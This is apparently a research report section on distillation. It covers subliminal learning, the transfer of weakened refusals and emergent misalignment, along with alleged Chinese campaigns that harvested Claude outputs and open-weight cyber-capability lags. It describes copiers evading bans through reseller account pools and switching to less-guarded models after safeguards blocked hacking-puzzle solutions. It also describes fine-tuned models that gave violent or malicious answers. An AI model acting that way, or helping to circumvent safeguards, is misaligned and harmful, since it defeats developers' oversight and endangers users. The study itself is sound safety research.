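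Developers can reduce a model's dangerous abilities when they have a reason to. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November 2026, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before release, after the Chinese government proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure.

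So Anthropic's prediction describes the models reasonably well, but it explains them much less well. Showing that distillation weakened a model's safeguards would require comparing the same model trained with and without the teacher's answers, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any of the accused companies.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A trainer can look for refusals and political opinions because they are visible in the training text. But *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found that a student can also acquire a trait that nobody can see in the data.

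Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Take a model and instruct it to have a trait, such as a love of owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random-looking numbers, and throw out any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. This is the student.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

GPT-4.1 nano named the owl about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time after training on an owl-loving teacher's numbers. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect, so training on numbers alone didn't cause the change. The trait can also affect how a student writes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), for example, a cat-loving teacher's student answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

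More harmful traits also carried over to the student. Cloud and colleagues took lists of numbers generated by a teacher that had become malicious through fine-tuning, removed numbers with sinister associations, and trained a student on the rest. Some of the student's answers to ordinary questions recommended violence.

The effect seems to occur only when the student started from the same model as the teacher, or from a very close relative. Training on numbers from one model usually did not pass its traits to a student built on another. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model.

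### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about a single, very small training step. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that teacher and student both start with. Training towards the trait moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. For a given input, let $J$ be the table of the rates at which each of the model's outputs changes with each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$.

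Now train the student to match the teacher on that input, using half the squared difference as the loss. One step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \delta$$

Whether that step goes towards the teacher or away from it depends on the sign of its product with $\delta$:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step can never point away from the teacher. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If $\delta$ was itself a small training step towards a preference for owls, the student's preference for owls can't go down.

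Suppose a teacher and a student start as identical toy models with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both set to 0. The numbers each model writes depend on $a + b$, and its preference for owls depends on $a$ alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its $a$ to 0.1, which also shifts its numbers by 0.1. The student then trains only on those numbers. Training splits the correction equally between the student's two parameters, so both end at 0.05. The student now writes the same numbers as the teacher and has half the teacher's preference for owls.

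An unrelated student trained on the same numbers also ends with both parameters at 0.05, but its liking for owls depends on $a - b$, so it stays at 0. In this example, the trait passes only to a student that shares the teacher's internal arrangement.

The proof doesn't establish the size of the effect, which could be zero. It covers one tiny training step, while real fine-tuning takes many larger ones. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters were altered, but the teacher in the owl experiment was only prompted to love owls, so the proof is more of an analogy for that experiment.

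Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. It shows up reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so that explanation is hard to check for the GPT models. If that explanation is right, the effect is less of a concern for a copier who retrains all of a student's parameters.

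### How much lost caution passes through harmless answers

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a teacher's loss of caution carries over to a student that trains only on answers to harmless prompts.

The teachers were two small chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with their refusals weakened to five different degrees. At each setting, the teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student, which was a copy of the original model, was trained on the answers. A control student was trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered. It omits the weakest setting, at which hardly anything changed.

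| Weakening of the teacher's refusals | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Slight | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The transfer ratio is the student's increase over the control student, divided by the teacher's increase over its unaltered self:

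$$\tau = \frac{\text{student} - \text{control student}}{\text{altered teacher} - \text{unaltered teacher}}$$

For the most strongly altered Qwen teacher, this ratio is $(60 - 6)/(92 - 4)$, so the student's loss of refusals was about 61% as large as the teacher's. The Llama students stayed almost as cautious as before until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, and then the ratio rose to between 0.25 and 0.32. The lower figure is more trustworthy, because 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled at the strongest setting.

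The control students answered only 2 and 6 of the harmful requests, so fine-tuning on harmless answers did little to weaken refusals here when the teacher behaved safely.

The individual figures are rough because each model was tested on only 100 requests, with GPT-4.1 as the only judge. Qwen's figure of 60 has a 95% interval of about 50 to 69. That is still far above the control student's 3 to 13, so chance is unlikely to explain the effect.

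It is less clear whether this transfer should be called "subliminal". The prompts were harmless, but König and colleagues discarded answers only for repetition and similar failures. A teacher with weakened refusals may well answer ordinary questions more eagerly or with fewer warnings, and a student could learn that from the visible text. König and colleagues also trained their students with a form of LoRA, and they haven't yet tried disturbing the teacher in a random direction, which would show whether any disturbance does the same damage.

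### Altered teachers and unrelated students

If someone strips the refusals from an open-weight model and trains a copy of the original on the stripped model's harmless answers, the copy will probably lose some of its refusals too. A deliberate attacker gains little from this, since they already have a model that doesn't refuse, but honest developers are at risk. A company might download a modified model, use it to write harmless training data for a student with the same base, inspect every example and find nothing wrong, and still end up with a student that refuses less. The company should therefore test the student as well as inspect the data.

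The proof requires the teacher and the copy to have the same starting parameters, which is a stricter condition than being in "the same family". Developers often train the small and large versions of a model separately, from different starting parameters, even though the versions share a name. König and colleagues only paired a model with itself.

If a copier alters a closed model through a fine-tuning service and uses it as the teacher, the student will usually be an open-weight model from another company, so hidden signals in the teacher's harmless answers should have little effect on it. The exception would be if the same developer had built both models from a common ancestor. The same reasoning applies to good traits, so a student built on Qwen shouldn't pick up Claude's caution by training on Claude's programming answers.

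A test by the AI company CTGT is consistent with this, if its student came from a different model family than the teacher. CTGT trained a student for financial reasoning on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and expected it to inherit some censorship. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the teacher answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT found only that students don't always inherit the censorship, and it has an interest in that result because it sells custom distilled models.

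Choosing a student from a different model family than the teacher protects only against traits passed through hidden signals. In Tang and Yen's experiment, a Qwen teacher's attitude to risk passed to an IBM Granite student about as well as to a Qwen student. The students were trained on written answers, from which a model of any family can learn which considerations the teacher mentions and which it ignores.

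What a student learns from visible text can also affect its behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security class. Someone who trains a student on a teacher's answers to one narrow task may therefore change how it behaves on other tasks, and the change can depend on the apparent reason for each answer as much as on its content.

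## What is known about the large-scale copying of frontier models?

Between January 2025 and September 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused eight Chinese developers of training models on the outputs of American models without permission. There is fairly strong evidence that several of them sent enormous numbers of requests to Claude through accounts that hid who was asking, although nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. There is much less evidence about how much the answers improved their models. The published figures are counts of requests, and no outsider has measured the improvement.

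### The first accusations

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with a reported training cost of roughly $6 million. Many people called the release a Sputnik moment for American AI, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI announced soon afterwards that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, and that it had investigated DeepSeek, among others.

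On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the US House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of disguising its requests in new ways, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). On the same day, Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning and blamed both private companies and state-aligned actors, according to Fox News.

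Anthropic published far larger numbers on 23 February. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, which run large pools of accounts and spread the traffic across Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms.

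The US government made a similar accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of a campaign larger than the first three combined, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

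### What the copiers asked Claude for

The requests in these campaigns were mostly for reasoning, agent work and grading.

Anthropic hides Claude's raw reasoning traces, so the copiers had to obtain its reasoning indirectly. In the campaign it attributes to DeepSeek, Anthropic found prompts that asked Claude to explain the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. The resulting text is a reconstruction that may not match how Claude reached the answer. It can still be useful for training, as the flawed solutions in *s1* were.

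MiniMax mainly targeted agent work, and its requests concentrated on programming and tool use. Moonshot's requests covered these too, along with data analysis, images and operating ordinary computer software. Recorded examples are scarce in these areas, and Raoof and colleagues found large gains there from training on another model's runs.

When Claude is used as a grader, the student model learns from Claude's marks, which serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, rather than by imitating Claude's answers. A student trained this way can in principle surpass its teacher at the task, because grading an answer is often easier than writing one. Anthropic also describes requests for tens of thousands of distinct tasks to use in such training. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that reinforcement learning increasingly determines who leads, and that distillation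 lets a competitor extract the results of that training.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had developed it by distilling Anthropic's Fable, using an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of accessing American models. The Washington Examiner reported his statement in *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. The charge was more serious than earlier ones because Fable was Anthropic's strongest generally available model and K3 was one of the most capable Chinese models.

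Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 came out. That would be enough time to collect Fable's answers and fine-tune a model on them, but not to pre-train a large model. If K3 was trained on Fable's answers, as alleged, they can have influenced only the last stages of its training.

Kratsios offered no public evidence for the accusation, and Anthropic's account, published in September, doesn't provide it either. In it, Anthropic describes Moonshot's traffic as going overwhelmingly to Opus, a less capable line of models than Fable. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and Z.ai is the only company it describes as targeting Fable. Anthropic may have given the government evidence that it hasn't published, but for now the government's claim is the only public basis for linking Fable to K3.

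### The September figures

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes new campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table compares its counts with those from February. Because the periods differ so much in length, the table also gives daily averages, calculated by dividing each count by the number of days.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
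|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – | – |
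| SenseTime | – | no count | – | – |

Alibaba's campaign is the largest that Anthropic has measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Every request included the same instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators then converted the saved text into fine-tuning examples for three generations of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another. The 28 million reported in June probably overlaps with the 151 million, so the two shouldn't be added together. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

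Alibaba's staff also used Claude to write software for model development and help with research on model design. This breaks Anthropic's rules, but it isn't distillation, and programmers commonly use Claude for similar work.

### Customers who got Claude without knowing it

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek used a new method, forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed questions meant for Kimi to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek selected customers who were using certain coding tools and forwarded their requests to Claude Opus.

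Real customers give someone building a training set the kinds of questions that the finished model will have to answer. This is useful because Guha and colleagues found that the choice of questions matters a lot. The customers also pay for the service while the data accumulates.

Xiaomi instead answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions and later replayed them to Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran a free trial of one model partly to collect such sessions, because most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing is suggestive, but companies also commonly offer free trials to attract developers.

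The forwarded requests contained a lot that their senders would not have wanted an American company to read. Anthropic says they included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user it thinks was affiliated with the Chinese military. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was forwarding their requests.

Anyone who judged Kimi or DeepSeek through these companies' own services in that period may have been judging Claude, though Anthropic doesn't draw this conclusion itself. Testers who run the models' weights on their own hardware avoid this problem.

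### Buying the answers second-hand

A company can get a model's answers without an account by buying saved conversations. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with American models, usually without telling them, and sell the records. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included conversations bought from such vendors. A count of SenseTime's own requests would not include these conversations, because they came from ordinary users asking ordinary questions.

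According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, leaving out even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that its purpose was to harvest conversations. That may be right, but the selection could also have a commercial explanation. Customers in China can get Chinese models directly, so a reseller makes its money on the American models they can't get that way.

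### Z.ai and the search for hacking skill

Most of these companies wanted to copy general abilities. Z.ai, which Anthropic calls by its Chinese name, Zhipu, is the only one Anthropic accuses of seeking a skill that safeguards exist to restrict, so it is the most important case for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities.

Z.ai's first campaign resembled the others. Over ten days in June, it rotated through 273 accounts to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic counted over 3 million exchanges. In most of them Claude cleaned up reasoning, including 770,609 in which the reasoning had originally come from Claude. Z.ai also had Claude write tasks, supply solutions, score training data and judge other models' answers.

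The second campaign came before the release of GLM-5.3. Anthropic describes it as follows:

1. Z.ai's researchers took public collections of known software flaws and turned them into hacking puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program.
2. They tried to get solutions from Claude Fable, whose cyber safeguards are stronger than those of other Claude models.
3. The safeguards spoiled enough of the results that they gave up on Fable.
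4. They moved to the best model of another American developer, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers.

Anthropic says it saw employees switch expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. If so, Fable's safeguards worked, but Z.ai still got its training data. A copier can use whichever strong model is least guarded, and that can be an older model from the same developer, as Opus 4.6 was.

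How much Z.ai gained is unknown. Anthropic gives no separate count for the hacking puzzles, and it could see only part of the campaign because the solutions came from another developer's model. In the closest published experiment, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on o3's solutions to hacking puzzles and found no improvement. Harder puzzles and a much stronger teacher might well have more effect.

GLM-5.3 was capable of complex attacks in Irregular's controlled tests. This fits Anthropic's account, but one would expect the same of a good programming model whose developer trained it on security puzzles without any help from American models. Developers everywhere, including OpenAI, use hacking puzzles for training and testing, so an interest in them isn't sinister by itself. Anthropic's claim that Z.ai chose its teacher model based on how rarely it refused requests is more telling, if true.

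### Connecting the accounts to the companies

To show that a company has distilled Claude, Anthropic has to establish that many accounts belong to one operation, that the company runs it, and that the company trains models on Claude's answers.

It is easiest to show that many accounts belong to a single operation, because Anthropic can see all their traffic. In the February campaign that it attributes to DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. One ordinary request for data analysis is not evidence of coordination, but unrelated customers are unlikely to send tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts that behave alike.

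Anthropic attributed the copying to particular companies using internet addresses, infrastructure details and request metadata. It says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of the traffic attributed to MiniMax fitted that company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of that traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has high confidence in every attribution.

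Resellers make it harder to tell which company sent a request. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. So even if Anthropic identified the right companies, it may have attributed some exchanges to the wrong one.

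In February, the claim that the answers were used for training was largely an inference from the form of the requests. By September the evidence was more direct, because the companies had been using Claude for the distillation work itself, and their requests showed Anthropic what the data was for. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs.

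Outsiders can check hardly any of this, because Anthropic has published descriptions of its logs but not the logs themselves, which contain other people's data. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, since it competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on chip exports. It argued in its February post that copying explains much of the progress that people take as proof that the controls don't work. But the September report is embarrassing for Anthropic, which had to admit that 151 million exchanges with one competitor got through its defences in three months. The company probably wouldn't have invented a threat that made its defences look so weak. An independent auditor with access to the logs could settle most of the doubts about attribution, but no such audit has appeared.

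### The American agencies' advisory and its dates

Two days before Anthropic's report, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as Z.ai's teacher models. The claim about Claude Opus 4.8 agrees with Anthropic's account.

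The agencies probably relied largely on the American developers' own records, because only those would show which model answered which request. An intelligence agency may also have sources that a company lacks. The advisory should therefore count as partial confirmation of the companies' charges rather than as an independent finding.

The advisory also contains careless errors about dates. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out later, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4, so DeepSeek can't have used them to train the original R1. Another of the eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after the stated period had ended.

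The most charitable reading is that the agencies meant the whole R1 and V3 series, which DeepSeek kept updating through 2025, and ended the period too early. That would explain most of the list, but it would give little support to the most famous accusation, that DeepSeek built the original R1 by copying. The only listed teachers that could have contributed to that model are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative, and none of these is a reasoning model. The list leaves out o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that was available at the time.

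The advisory's list of models that it accuses Moonshot of distilling is also odd. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away, and it has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model. These slips mean that the advisory's details are less reliable than their precision suggests, though they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen. Claims that rest on the advisory alone, such as StepFun's use of nine American models, deserve some caution.

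The agencies are more careful about the Chinese state's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that this is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. In February, Anthropic told Fox News that it had no evidence of direct coordination by the government.

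### What DeepSeek's training really cost

The NSA, CISA and FBI also call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that the company got by distillation. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it built R1 on.

The complaint is right that the figure is incomplete, but purchased answers are an unlikely place to find the missing money. At 16 cents each, the price of a long answer from Claude Opus 5.5, a million answers would cost $160,000, or about 3% of $5.6 million. Research is a far larger omission. The $5.6 million covers V3's final training run, and such runs took only about 10% to 23% of research computing at the companies Denain and Wu studied. If DeepSeek's share was somewhere in that range, its total would be roughly $25 million to $58 million, with no distillation at all. (Those shares cover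 whole companies over a year, so this is only a rough guide.)

The agencies might be counting what American companies spent to be able to produce the answers as part of the "true cost", which would then run into billions. But nobody adds the cost of developing a compiler to the price of a program written with it, and by that accounting Alpaca cost far more than $600 too. Whoever DeepSeek learned from, $5.6 million was never the price of building a frontier model from nothing. People who treated it as such, including many investors, were comparing DeepSeek's last training run with other companies' entire budgets.

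### The replies from China

The Chinese government has denied the charges each time. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the accusation about Kimi K3, the Ministry of Commerce gave the first direct reply from the government in Beijing. It flatly denied that Chinese companies have distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the agencies' advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

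The denial can't be literally true, because Chinese researchers have published descriptions of distilling American models. The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which The Straits Times carried in November 2026, found several such descriptions. In November 2024, two months before R1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described building training sets for smaller Qwen models. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write the examples that weren't in Chinese, then improved and graded the results.

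These papers are the best evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers, since the people who did the work wrote them. They show that distilling American models is normal in China. But they describe open research with thousands of examples and don't mention fraudulent accounts or millions of requests, so they don't show that the secret campaigns took place.

Chinese officials were milder in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators, who defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official said the regulators were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though no government document contains instructions for companies to distil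 American models. Some Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

The counter-charge that American companies do it too is a fair point about consistency. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Fortune (2026) contrasts Anthropic's complaint with the $1.5 billion the company paid in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit by writers who accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries for training. Neither example has any bearing on whether Anthropic's counts are accurate, and neither involves tens of thousands of accounts under false names.

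### What the exchange counts can show

The figure of 151 million exchanges doesn't measure how much of Claude's capability Qwen acquired.

An exchange can be a one-line reply or thousands of tokens of reasoning, and a single agent task can take hundreds of exchanges. If each turn counts as one exchange and tasks average 182 turns, as in *MindForge*, then 151 million exchanges cover only about 830,000 tasks. That is still a very large training set, eight times the size of the one that doubled a student's scores in *OpenThoughts-Agent*.

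Many exchanges were also not used directly to train the student model. Z.ai used most of its June exchanges to clean text, and Moonshot may have used some answers only to serve customers. Among the exchanges that were used for training, the later ones probably added less than the first, as the success of the small training set in *s1* suggests. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could therefore have improved its model more than their small share of the February count implies, particularly if DeepSeek chose them carefully.

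The counts are too low in other respects. They include only what Anthropic detected on its own service, so they leave out copying of GPT and Gemini, conversations bought from resellers, and every account that Anthropic missed. They also cover short periods, just two weeks for DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges.

The counts are good evidence of effort. Companies don't run thousands of accounts for months, and replace them after each ban, unless they think the answers are worth having. But the counts don't measure how much ability the companies gained. Klein told Fox News that Anthropic couldn't quantify the improvement precisely, though he called it "meaningful" and "substantial". A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for China's progress, and two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, but none of them gave a measurement.

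The people who know the Chinese developers' work are easier to believe on this point, at least about the word "main". A company with Claude's answers but without good engineers and a good base model would not have produced Kimi K3.

Anthropic could narrow the range. It reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in reasoning, programming and agent work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contain little about them, which would extend the chemistry result of Kaunismaa and colleagues to two more fields. But its report gives no models, scores or methods for either finding. Anthropic has the questions sent by Alibaba and the others, along with Claude's answers. It could fine-tune an open-weight Qwen model on a sample of these exchanges,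 compare it with the same model trained on an equal amount of other text, and publish the difference.

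## How soon do frontier abilities reach models that anyone can run?

Several groups have measured the lag between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and seven months. Distillation is only one possible reason the lag is so short, and nobody has published how much Claude's answers improved Qwen or Kimi. An open-weight model that matches a closed one on a test may still be too big for most people to run, or too unreliable to help them do harm.

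### How Epoch AI gets four months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points.

For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model released so far and found the most recent day on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that day. This rule favors open models. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-runs. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

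Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, so by score alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily, so the models may count as level under the generous rule.

Epoch also counts a lag only from the date a model first surpasses the open model's level. Suppose a closed model comes out in January, an open model equals it in June, and no better model appears until July. Most people would call that a five-month lag, but under Epoch's rule the lag in June is zero, because no model has yet surpassed the open one. This partly explains why an 8-point gap can correspond to a four-month lag, even though OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

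Counting from the first closed model at the same level doesn't always give a longer lag, though. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts this way using a different index and finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

### The lag in cyberattack skills

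The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in dangerous cyber abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covers the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

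AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading cyber model even when it came out seven months earlier. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model can stall from poor planning as easily as from a lack of hacking skill.

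The resulting lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and it doesn't claim that open models will match the next jump as quickly. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview brought some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI has seen in its testing.

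A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber in October 2026. It uses a special version of the ECI based on about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test how well a model builds exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. There seems to be no published estimate in months for Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 in joint British and American tests of offensive cyber skills but was far behind the leading American models.

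| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
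| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

I wouldn't read a trend into these figures. AISI's lag shrank and Epoch's general lag grew, but they measure different abilities by different rules, and a single strong release can move either by months. The lag has also varied a lot in the past. Using a machine learning benchmark called WeirdML, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek's R1 arrived four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), puts the lag at three to twelve months depending on the ability, which seems about right.

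### Public tests probably flatter open models

Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions model developers can't see. Epoch thinks the developers of open models may tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open models and the frontier by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from the testing, because people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies for open models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

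CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It also turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would lower their scores less. The table gives some of its results, in percent. The only private test in the table is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
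| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The tests in the first two rows have become too easy to separate the models, so the lag seems to vanish there. GLM-5.2 was well behind on PortBench and the two hacking tests. Z.ai had claimed that its model's programming ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

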